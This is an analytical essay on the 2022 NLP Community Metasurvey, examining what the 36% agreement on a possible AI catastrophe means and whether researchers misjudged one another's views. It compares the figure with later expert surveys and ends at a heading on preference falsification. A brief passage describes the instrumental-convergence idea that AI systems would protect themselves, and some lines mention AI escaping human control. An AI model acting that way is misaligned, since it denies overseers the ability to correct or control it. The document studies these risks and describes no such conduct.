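# The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey and the question of pluralistic ignorance about AI risk

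## How the survey was run and what it asked

The NLP Community Metasurvey was an opinion survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. It ran in May and June 2022, and it bears on whether researchers know how worried their colleagues are about AI. According to *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), respondents marked whether they agreed with each of 32 disputed statements, then guessed what percentage of their peers would agree. One statement concerned a catastrophe caused by AI. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed, and the average guess was 37%. A large gap between the two figures would have suggested pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group systematically misestimate what their peers privately think.

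The survey ran some months before ChatGPT's release, when people were arguing about OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had been announced that spring. Both are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their fluency had revived an old argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Michael and colleagues used the term in other statements but not in the one about catastrophe. They deliberately left it undefined because they expected some respondents to object to any definition, and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use it.

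### Why ask people to guess at other people's opinions

A second-order belief, which Michael and colleagues call a "sociological belief", is a belief about what other people believe. For example, a researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe holds a first-order belief, while their impression that most colleagues would scoff at the idea is a second-order belief. The second-order belief can be wrong whether or not the first-order belief is right.

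In the first version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) gave practical reasons for measuring such beliefs. An early-career researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dislike it. Authors can spend pages defending a position as provocative when most of their readers already hold it. Others build on a premise they wrongly take to be settled, and end up talking mainly to people who share their assumptions. Conferences and social media are poor guides to what colleagues think, because people gravitate towards those like themselves and hear most from prominent researchers.

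The idea came from philosophy. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) argued that a field's "received wisdom", the views one may assume without argument, probably depends less on what most members believe than on what most members think most members believe. They imagined a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by virtue of meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements whose truth depends on the world. She would like to use the distinction in an article, but drops it because she thinks most of the profession rejects it. If most of the profession accepts it, her article is weaker for no good reason. In fact, 71% of philosophers who took a side accepted the distinction, while the average estimate of that share was 50%.

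PhilPapers, the online philosophy index behind the project, counts 3,226 respondents to its survey of November 2009 and 727 to the accompanying metasurvey, which asked people to predict the survey's results. Bourget and Chalmers drew their main conclusions from a narrower group, the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments. Of these, 931 answered the survey and 216 the metasurvey, and individual predictions were off by about 15 percentage points on average. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers attribute the steep drop in participation to the greater mental effort of predicting. The metasurvey required at least three percentages for each of 30 questions.

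*Metasurvey* (Grace, 2016), an informal attempt closer to AI, also invited readers of the AI Impacts blog to guess the median answers that authors at two machine learning conferences would give about the future of AI. Any reader could take part. Michael and colleagues wanted researchers' predictions about their own field, so they asked researchers for both their own views and their predictions of their peers' views in a single questionnaire of about 20 minutes.

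### From a statement to an average prediction

The NLP Community Metasurvey focused on issues that NLP researchers often discuss and publicly dispute, especially those where people seem to think they are in the minority or to take agreement for granted. The authors brainstormed a long list, voted to narrow it to roughly 30, and tested the wording in February and March 2022 on about 26 people in six pilot groups, then asked them in group calls about leading or unclear phrasing. Because the final 32 statements were chosen this way, they are not a random sample of the topics NLP researchers have opinions about, and they lean towards matters on which people already have an impression of the majority view. The number of statements on which the field misjudged its own opinions is therefore a poor estimate of how often it does so in general.

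Six of the final statements were about the state of the field, four about scaling up models and the value of linguistic theory, four about AGI and major risks, three about whether models can understand language, seven about promising research programmes and eight about ethics. Everyone saw the same wording of each statement, which was usually strong. The researchers considered showing some respondents a negated version, a common guard against people's tendency to agree with any statement they are shown, but decided this would make the results too hard to interpret.

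For each statement a respondent chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". There was no neutral middle, because the authors wanted people to work out which side they stood on. The instructions told anyone with even a slight leaning to pick one of the weak answers, so that "depends, leaning negative" became "weakly disagree". People who could not place themselves on either side had three ways to opt out:

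- they were insufficiently informed on the issue;
- they thought the question ill-posed;
- they preferred not to say.

Opt-outs made up less than 20% of responses on every statement and less than 10% on three quarters of the statements. The published percentages exclude opt-outs and combine "agree" with "weakly agree". If 100 people see a statement, 10 opt out and 45 choose either form of agreement, the published figure is 45 out of 90, or 50%.

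At the end of each themed section, respondents saw its statements again and predicted what share of people would agree with each, choosing from 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. They could skip these questions, though the instructions encouraged a best guess. The instructions defined the share as a percentage of those who take a side, within a defined population of recently published authors. This avoided a problem that Bourget and Chalmers had in their survey of philosophers, who greatly underestimated how many colleagues would give an answer outside the main options. Bourget and Chalmers had to remove those answers and rescale everything before they could compare predictions with results.

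To turn ranges into an average, Michael and colleagues treated each one as its midpoint: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Take three invented respondents. Ana picks 0–20% for some statement, Ben picks 20–40% and Chloe picks 60–80%. The average prediction is

(10 + 30 + 70) ÷ 3 ≈ 37%.

If 40% of respondents agree with the statement, the gap (the actual percentage minus the average predicted one) is about 3 points, even though Ana's midpoint was 30 points too low and Chloe's was 30 points too high. Only Ben's was close. A small gap can therefore mean that most people guessed well, or that their errors ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. Readers can tell which from the published charts, which show how the guesses were spread over the five ranges for every statement.

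The ranges are also coarse. If every respondent knew that exactly 38% agreed with a statement, all of them would tick 20–40%, the average prediction would come out at 30%, and the survey would record an 8-point gap even though no one was wrong. Gaps of less than 10 points in either direction therefore deserve little weight. The authors also caution that the error bars around the average predictions may be too narrow, because the midpoints hide differences within a range.

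Respondents also rated their confidence in their predictions, but the ratings were of little use. In the 2022 version, Michael and colleagues reported that the 5% who called themselves completely confident did worst, missing by 20.9 points on average. Those who were slightly confident did best, missing by 18.5 points on average. The researchers had considered discarding the less confident predictions but kept them all.

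### Who answered

The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. The survey's organizers counted 6,323 eligible people using the ACL's online archive. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the criterion. All published results are based on those 327, about 5% of the eligible researchers.

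Bourget and Chalmers had reached 47% of their target group by collecting every member's email address and writing to them up to three times. Michael and colleagues relied mostly on open advertising. They emailed the ACL membership list, posted on Twitter and in Slack channels, and handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also wrote personally to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers. They promised to donate $10 to a charity of the respondent's choice for each completed survey.

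The 327 respondents were not a random sample, and bias from who chose to answer is a larger worry than sampling error. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about five points for percentages near 50%. Of the respondents, 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter, and about three quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. Academics made up 73% and people in industry 22%, and about 41% were faculty or senior managers. The researchers had no exact profile of the 6,323, but they could compare their respondents with the ACL's 2021 membership figures.

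| Group | Share of respondents | Share of ACL members |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Asia and Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| of which China | 3% | 9% |
| of which India | 1% | 5% |
| of which Japan | 0.8% | 5% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |

The authors noticed the lack of answers from China while the survey was still open. One of them shared the survey on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. The personal emails went to many authors in Asia, but few replied.

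Pollsters often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting, which means counting some answers more and others less until the sample matches the population. Based on the membership figures, each respondent in the United States would count as 0.6 of a person, each one in China as three and each one in Japan as about six. Michael and colleagues decided against this. ACL members are not the same people as recently published ACL authors, so weights based on the membership list could introduce a new bias. Only about ten respondents (3% of 327) were in China and about three (0.8%) in Japan, so multiplying their answers would mostly amplify chance. Those few are also probably not typical of their compatriots, most of whom did not respond. These seem good reasons, but the unweighted percentages describe a largely American and academic group, and nobody can say with confidence how far the whole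 field would differ.

The paper partly defends sampling Twitter users on the grounds that much of the field's public debate took place there in 2022. If researchers form their impressions of one another on Twitter, the sample at least draws on the people taking part in that debate.

That defence is weaker for the comparison between predictions and results. Respondents were guessing about all recently published ACL authors, while the "actual" figure comes from the 327 who answered. If the sample differs from the field, a correct guess about the field can miss the survey result, and a wrong one can match it. Michael and colleagues raise this problem when discussing the statement that private firms have too much influence over NLP. Among academics 82% agreed with it, against 58% of people in industry, so a respondent who pictured a field with more industry researchers would reasonably have predicted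 a lower figure than this mostly academic sample produced. Respondents were not asked to predict who would take the survey, so the mix they pictured is unknown.

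## What the 36% who agreed about catastrophe were agreeing to

The 36% agreed it is "plausible" that, before the century ends, the "decisions" of AI or machine learning systems could lead to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They may have had different events in mind or disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe was.

### The words of the statement

The result is ambiguous mainly because of the word "plausible". Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some people may read it as "possible" and others as "likely", a large difference when the subject is a global catastrophe. The word "could" weakens the claim further. When Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the survey, presented the results on an online forum in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a commenter suggested that one person might take "plausible" to mean a chance of 1% or more, while another would apply it to anything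 short of the impossible, such as a storyline they would accept in a film. Bowman agreed and explained that pilot participants had encouraged the team to choose wordings that people would see as controversial.

The NLP Community Metasurvey adjusted the wording of its statements until people disagreed about them. That suited a survey of the field's disputes, but it means the 36% partly reflects the wording. A statement adjusted this way will tend to divide researchers whether the typical one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 30%. If the statement had used the word "likely", fewer people would presumably have agreed.

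The phrase about decisions covered very different events. In written comments, some respondents called the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous because nobody would ever give it the "big red button", although the statement used nuclear war only as a measure of size. Others thought that if countries were already close to war, a mistake by a system supplying even a minor warning signal could be disastrous. Bowman mentions comments about systems that set off a weapons launch because they fail in conditions unlike their training data. None of these scenarios requires a machine with aims of its own. Other respondents objected to the word "decisions", since people choose a system's training data, design, tests and uses. Someone with that objection might have disagreed with the statement or opted out, despite worrying about the same accident.

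Some respondents found the comparison with all-out nuclear war far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates the share who are seriously concerned about harm from AI. That seems right if serious concern includes harms well short of nuclear war. But 36% could easily overstate the share who expect a catastrophe on that scale, because anyone who reads "plausible" as "possible" can agree without expecting one. Michael and colleagues also suspect that some people, answering quickly, replaced a hard question with an easier one or used their answer to side with or against a familiar camp.

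The percentage also doesn't show how strongly people held the view, since even a slight leaning counts as agreement. It excludes people who opted out of the question, who were fewer than 20% of respondents on every statement, so between 29% and 36% of all 327 respondents agreed, or roughly 95 to 118 people.

The 36% figure is the share of respondents who agreed that catastrophe is plausible, not a "probability of doom", the informal name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Suppose 100 researchers all put that chance at 2%, and 36 of them consider 2% enough to call an event plausible. The survey would record 36% agreement even though all 100 think catastrophe is very unlikely.

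### Who agreed, and what else they believed

Women (46%) and people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%) agreed more often than respondents as a whole. Women were about a quarter of the sample, so about a third of everyone else must have agreed. Michael and colleagues suggest that because technology has disproportionately harmed these groups, they may be more pessimistic about people's ability to manage dangerous systems. The survey did not test this explanation. Minority status was also only weakly correlated with agreement (0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

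Well over half of the respondents who thought a catastrophe plausible also expected future NLP research to have a good effect on the world overall. These people made up 23% of all respondents. Of those who took a side on NLP's future effect, 87% expected it to be good. Among these optimists, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who disagreed with them. Michael and colleagues suggest that many people either did not take "plausible" to mean "likely" or thought the potential benefits large enough to outweigh the risk, but the survey answers don't show which.

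Some of the 36% may have feared AI because they think it works badly, rather than because they expect it to work too well. People who agreed about catastrophe tended to agree with the statements about AGI too. But Michael and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds answers that vary together, and the catastrophe statement was prominent in a cluster they labelled "Deep Learning Pessimism". That cluster also included the views that most NLP research is scientifically dubious and that work on explaining models is on the wrong track. The beliefs that AGI matters and that the field is moving towards it were prominent in a different cluster. Each cluster accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, so neither represents a distinct camp of researchers.

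### How the press reported the figure

Journalists tended to present the 36% as a measure of fear among AI scientists in general. Felton (2022), in *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, generalized from NLP researchers to AI researchers in the headline, but kept the word "plausible", the objections to the nuclear comparison and the 23% who held both views. Other coverage was less careful, such as Best Life's *36% of Scientists Are Afraid Robots May Inflict "Judgment Day" on Humans*. Its headline borrowed "Judgment Day" from the film *Terminator 2* and described the scientists as afraid, although respondents were not asked about fear. The article quotes Julian Michael, who had told *The Times* that some respondents probably had renegade AI in mind but that others meant "more classic geopolitical disasters with AI splashed in".

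The figure drew publicity again in April 2023, after Stanford University included it in an annual report on AI. In *Fortune*, *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) credited Stanford with the survey and contrasted the 36% with experts who see AI's effect on society as positive, although most of the 36% were optimistic about the effects of their own field. IT-Online, using material from the company Atlas VPN, overstated the result most, reporting that over a third of experts believe AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. It also misquoted the survey statement, replacing "plausible" with the weaker "possible".

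### What later surveys asked

In October 2023 AI Impacts, whose blog had hosted the 2016 metasurvey, asked a far larger group about extinction. Its methods *FAQ* says it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from 2,778 people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and heard from 111. About 9% of them were AI safety researchers, many of whom Field reached through a fellowship in that subject.

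*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number whose answers the team used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports predictions collected in May and June 2026 from a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction.

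| Survey | What the experts were considering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |
| Grace and colleagues | The chance of human extinction or something as bad | 38–51% gave at least 10% |
| Field | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field | Whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
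| O'Donovan and colleagues | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion | Median 62% |

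Grace and colleagues deliberately varied their wording. Every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The share giving at least a 10% chance was 47% for the question about advances in AI generally, 41% for the one with a hundred-year limit, and 51% for the one specifying that people had failed to control AI. Failure of control is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, so that question should have drawn lower estimates than the general one. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance, but respondents evidently did not rate the narrower event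 as less likely.

The answers to the question about long-run effects show how much agreement could depend on the meaning of "plausible". An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 10% chance by 38% of respondents and at least a 5% chance by 58%. If these people had been given the NLP statement instead, lowering their threshold for "plausible" from 10% to 5% could have raised agreement by 20 points without anyone changing their estimate of the risk. The forecasting panel's median expert, whose estimate was 2% to 10% by 2100, could also have agreed or disagreed depending on the threshold.

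The 3.4% in London shows that few researchers put extinction first among their worries, but it doesn't show how many consider it possible, so it doesn't contradict the NLP result. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the 3,718 written answers, presents the figure in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as a corrective to media hype, and notes that existential risk did not make the top ten. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) came first. But someone who thinks a catastrophe plausible can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4% also excludes related concerns that were sorted into other categories. A further 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human direction. A fear of armed forces misusing AI would probably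 have gone under malicious use, though it could easily lead someone to agree with the NLP statement.

Field's two statements also measure separate beliefs. In the sample, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A danger can deserve professional attention and still get too much publicity. The least concerned respondents also knew least about the ideas behind the concern. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means to reach them, such as protecting themselves.

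The size of the harm matters at least as much. The forecasting panel's experts thought that an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion was more likely than not by 2050. They gave a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date a median chance of 1% to 5%, depending on the speed of progress. Some NLP researchers likewise commented that they would have agreed to a less extreme statement. The form of an answer can also change people's estimates of very small chances. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording shifted estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 by a factor of 750,000.

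### Whether such questions presuppose the threat

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take its survey in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich argues that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do any careful analysis before giving a number. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities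 treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, even if their guesses are unreliable, because people have often assumed that nobody working in AI is worried. AI Impacts adds that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Half of respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. AI Impacts also found that people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of such machines had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as respondents overall.

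This is good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers were especially likely to take the survey. It answers Dietterich's objection less well, since people who have hardly thought about a subject may be the most likely to be influenced by the question. The results from several different wordings are better evidence against his objection, but every wording mentioned the possibility of extinction and asked for a probability.

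Part of the objection does not apply to the NLP statement, because respondents did not have to assume that superhuman machines would exist. But they were still shown a single extreme outcome and invited to agree with it. Although Michael and colleagues accept that strong wording can lead respondents, they argue that a survey of controversies can hardly avoid it, and they cite their pilot tests and opt-out answers as safeguards. Most people who took a side on catastrophe disagreed, so the wording did not compel agreement, though it may have encouraged some.

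Across these surveys, the share of experts who appear worried runs from 3% to 77%. Different samples and dates must explain some of that range, but the kind of question seems to explain more. When AI Impacts assigned wordings at random to isolate their effect, the share giving at least a 10% chance varied by only about ten points. The differences are much larger between surveys that asked experts what worried them most, what they found plausible, or what they thought researchers should care about. The 36% is therefore a poor measure of how worried NLP researchers were in 2022. It is more useful for comparison with respondents' predictions of their peers' answers, because, as Michael and colleagues point out, the same ambiguities applied to both.

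## Pluralistic ignorance: did researchers misjudge one another?

NLP researchers' average prediction of their peers' views was off by only one percentage point on the question about catastrophe, but by as much as 30 points on other questions. Whether any of this counts as pluralistic ignorance depends on how the term is defined and how much can be inferred from an average prediction.

### What the term means

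In 1924 the social psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions". People have to infer what those around them feel and do from limited and sometimes misleading information. Allport and his student Daniel Katz named the phenomenon "pluralistic ignorance" in 1931. Katz had found that most White members of college fraternities said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did object, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

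*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) uses the term for any systematic over- or underestimation of peers. In the classic cases, such as the fraternities, most members privately reject something they believe most others accept. Miller adds that such a group is confidently mistaken about itself rather than unsure.

Miller and Deborah Prentice documented a clear case of pluralistic ignorance among Princeton students. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student, and less comfortable than their own friends. In an earlier study, Perkins and Berkowitz had students choose among five statements about alcohol. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two most permissive statements as their own view, but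 over 60% chose one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

The mistake seems to have affected how much students drank. Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned new students to group discussions of either the evidence that students misjudge their peers' comfort with drinking or responsible personal decisions. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misjudgment reported drinking less. These were self-reports, but random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the discussion.

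People also tend to assume that others' views are more like their own than they really are, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A group can show this effect, pluralistic ignorance, or both, and Miller distinguishes them by how they appear in data. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others' views, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's average estimate and the truth.

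Some invented guesses show how strong false consensus could leave no gap at all. Suppose the 36% who thought an AI catastrophe plausible guessed, on average, that 50% of their peers agreed, while the 64% who disagreed guessed 30%. The overall average would be

0.36 × 50 + 0.64 × 30 ≈ 37%.

Both camps could have overestimated their own support, and the survey would still have recorded 37%. Michael and colleagues do not break down the predictions by respondents' own answers, so their paper cannot show whether this happened.

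### Where predictions and answers differed

The table gives nine of the 32 statements. A positive gap means that respondents underestimated agreement.

| Statement | Predicted | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% | −1 |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
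| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% | +16 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | −30 |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% | +29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of models) | 65% | 88% | +23 |
| NLP's future impact on the world will be good | 71% | 87% | +16 |
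| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | +6 |

These numbers come from the paper's charts, which differ slightly from its text for a few other statements. For example, the share agreeing that private firms have too much influence is 77% in the charts and 74% in the text, and the share expecting industry to produce the most-cited research is 86% in the charts and 82% in the text. For the statement that NLP will need assumptions built in by experts, the average prediction is 37% in the charts and 31% in the main text.

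The gap between predicted and actual agreement on catastrophe is among the three smallest in the survey. The average absolute gap was about 12 points, and 19 of the 32 gaps were at least 10 points. Respondents' accuracy on catastrophe needs no special explanation, since Miller notes that people in the aggregate are usually very good at estimating how common a belief is.

The survey seems to have found pluralistic ignorance in the broad sense, most clearly about scaling. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most researchers thought. This fits one of the causes of pluralistic ignorance that Miller describes, in which members of a large group cannot observe everyone, so they judge by the most visible people, who may be unusual. At Vassar, a liberal college, for example, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently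 because the most liberal students and staff were also the most vocal.

Half of respondents thought that formal representations of language structure would be necessary for some important problems, but on average they predicted that only 38% would agree. That prediction was much closer to the share of men who agreed (42%) than to the share of women (65%). Respondents may have been thinking of the men in their field when they made their predictions, though the survey cannot confirm this.

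The makeup of the sample is unlikely to explain the large gap on interdisciplinary work. Academics, who were over-represented, agreed more often (85%) than people in industry (68%), but even the industry figure was well above the predicted 53%. Only 11% of respondents chose the correct range of 80–100%.

Few of the statements show pluralistic ignorance in the classic sense, in which a majority believes it is a minority. Even the scaling statement does not quite fit, because the average prediction of 47% agreement implied an almost evenly split field. The statement that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value fits better, since 67% agreed with it but the average prediction was 48%. Similarly, 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science, while the average prediction was 42%. Michael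 and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's scientific standards may be less likely to speak up in public, or that other researchers may dismiss those who do as unrepresentative.

Actual agreement about the risk of catastrophe was one point below what researchers had predicted. If they had been overlooking one another's worry, it should have been well above the prediction. Researchers also underestimated by 16 points how many of their colleagues were optimistic about NLP's future, and made an error of the same size about its past impact. Michael and colleagues infer that pessimists may be over-represented in public debate. If so, the debate made the field look more pessimistic than it was, which runs against the idea that its members were privately alarmed and thought everyone else was calm.

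People outside NLP may have judged NLP researchers' views less accurately than the researchers themselves did. In the comments on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, Bowman's forum post about the results, one reader had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it catastrophic. One comment is weak evidence, but an outsider could be surprised by the 36% figure even if researchers already knew it.

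### How far to trust the one-point gap

The average prediction can be accurate even when individual predictions are not, and individual predictions in this survey missed by about 20 points on average. The coarse answer ranges explain only part of this error, since someone who chose the right range could miss by at most 10 points. On the regulation statement, errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The average prediction of 35% was close to the actual 41%, but 31% of respondents chose 0–20%, so the others must have averaged about 46%.

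Michael and colleagues give no average individual error for the catastrophe statement alone, but some people must have guessed too high, because the average guess would have been only 30% if everyone had chosen the correct range. Others may have guessed far too low. A worried researcher who thought only one colleague in ten agreed would have felt much more isolated than they were. That could matter a great deal to them, but errors that cancel across the group are not pluralistic ignorance as Miller defines it.

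A second difficulty is that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle. Michael and colleagues raise this as a possible reason why respondents expected so many issues to be more evenly split than they were. The size of the effect can be estimated by fitting a straight line to the 32 pairs of numbers in the charts. This calculation is not in their paper. The line is roughly

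predicted = 25 + 0.44 × actual.

If predictions had been perfect, the line would have started at 0 and risen 10 points for every 10 points of actual agreement. Instead, the average prediction rose by only about 4.4 points. Respondents tended to predict agreement accurately for views that about 45% of them held, but they overestimated it for rarer views and underestimated it for more common ones.

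For a view held by 36%, the line gives a prediction of 25 + 0.44 × 36, or about 41%. Respondents' actual prediction was 37%, about 4 points lower. Predictions typically fell about 7 points from the line, so this difference is unremarkable and at most a faint sign that respondents underestimated concern about catastrophe. Fitting the line the other way, to estimate actual agreement from the prediction, would suggest a slight overestimate instead. Statements with an average prediction of 37% would be expected to have about 39% agreement, slightly more than the 36% who agreed about catastrophe.

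The same tendency to guess towards the middle accounts for much of the apparent misjudgement elsewhere. For a view held by 73%, the line gives 57%, which is exactly what respondents predicted for revolutionary change. For NLP's future impact it gives about 64%, so the actual prediction of 71% was more accurate than usual. Respondents may therefore have underestimated optimism more because they guessed cautiously than because pessimists were loud. Scaling is still an exception, because respondents predicted 47% and the line gives 33%, a difference of about twice the usual scatter.

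In the 2022 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues report that only 37% of respondents were completely or fairly confident in their predictions. Some of the larger gaps may therefore reflect cautious guesses by researchers who knew they were unsure what their colleagues thought, rather than confident mistakes.

The sample is a third source of doubt, because the 36% describes only those who answered. If the true figure for the field were 47%, the prediction of 37% would be a 10-point underestimate. Americans made up 58% of the sample and only 35% of ACL members, but that imbalance probably could not cause an error that large. No demographic group's membership had a correlation above about 0.19 with the catastrophe answer. Even if living in the United States were correlated that strongly, correcting the imbalance would move the result by only about 4 points, by a rough calculation.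 Differences between people who chose to answer and those who did not could still have caused a larger distortion.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Comparing predictions with answers can sometimes help identify the truth as well as misjudgement. Michael and colleagues discuss a rule for identifying the truth this way, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another.

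Suppose 100 people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60 wrongly say yes. Most of those 60 expect others to agree with them. The 40 who know the capital is Canberra also expect many people to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction might be 75% yes and 25% no. Since 40% actually say no, more than the predicted 25%, the rule selects "no". The method works because informed people can often predict the common mistake, while the people making it don't expect many others to disagree.

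The surprisingly popular rule does not clearly favor either answer on catastrophe. Agreement was one point lower than predicted and disagreement one point higher, but the survey's 20-point answer ranges are too wide to measure such a small difference. The rule also suits factual questions that a well-informed minority can answer, and nobody in 2022 knew whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. Michael and colleagues describe the rule's results on predictions as positive but more mixed, and they do not treat surprisingly popular answers in their own survey as true.

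### Evidence from climate change and later AI surveys

Research on climate change has gone further by testing what happens when people learn what others think. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. The paper treated errors of less than 5 points as too small to matter in practice, and noted that earlier work had used a threshold of 10. The NLP catastrophe gap would be small enough to count as accurate under either threshold.

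Those two countries also had the lowest and highest actual consensus, at 71% and 88%. A tendency to guess closer to the middle would produce this pattern, and Geiger and colleagues cite research showing that people generally overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones. The line fitted to the NLP results does not apply to the climate questions, which had a different format. Still, underestimating a large majority is weaker evidence of a distorted public debate than it first appears.

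Telling participants the true level of consensus may have made them slightly more willing to express a pro-climate opinion, but the estimated effect was tiny and its margin of uncertainty included zero. The discussions at Princeton had more success, perhaps because students talked to one another about the mistake. Miller argues that people find such corrections easier to accept when they come with an explanation of how everyone was misled. Michael and colleagues did not test whether publishing their results changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

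AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on 2024 surveys that asked people concerned with AI risk to predict one another's views. The respondents were about 125 alignment researchers and 250 members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The company recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums. They rated statements on a five-point scale, first giving their own views and then predicting those of their community as a whole.

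The alignment researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought the community did. The effective altruists overestimated the priority their peers gave to AI and other existential risks. On average, they expected a rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84.

The result for effective altruists may partly reflect who answered. A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* cited much larger surveys in which global poverty was the top priority, with AI risk close behind and animal welfare well below. In those surveys the most engaged members favoured long-term causes such as AI risk, while less engaged members favoured more immediate ones. If the most engaged members are also the most visible, others could easily mistake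 their priorities for everyone's.

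## Preference falsification: did researchers hide what they thought?

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of perceived social pressure. NLP researchers' predictions of their colleagues' views on catastrophe were accurate on average, but this does not show whether researchers said in public what they believed in private. People can judge their colleagues correctly even when many are hiding their views, and honesty does not prevent misjudgment.

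### Kuran's theory

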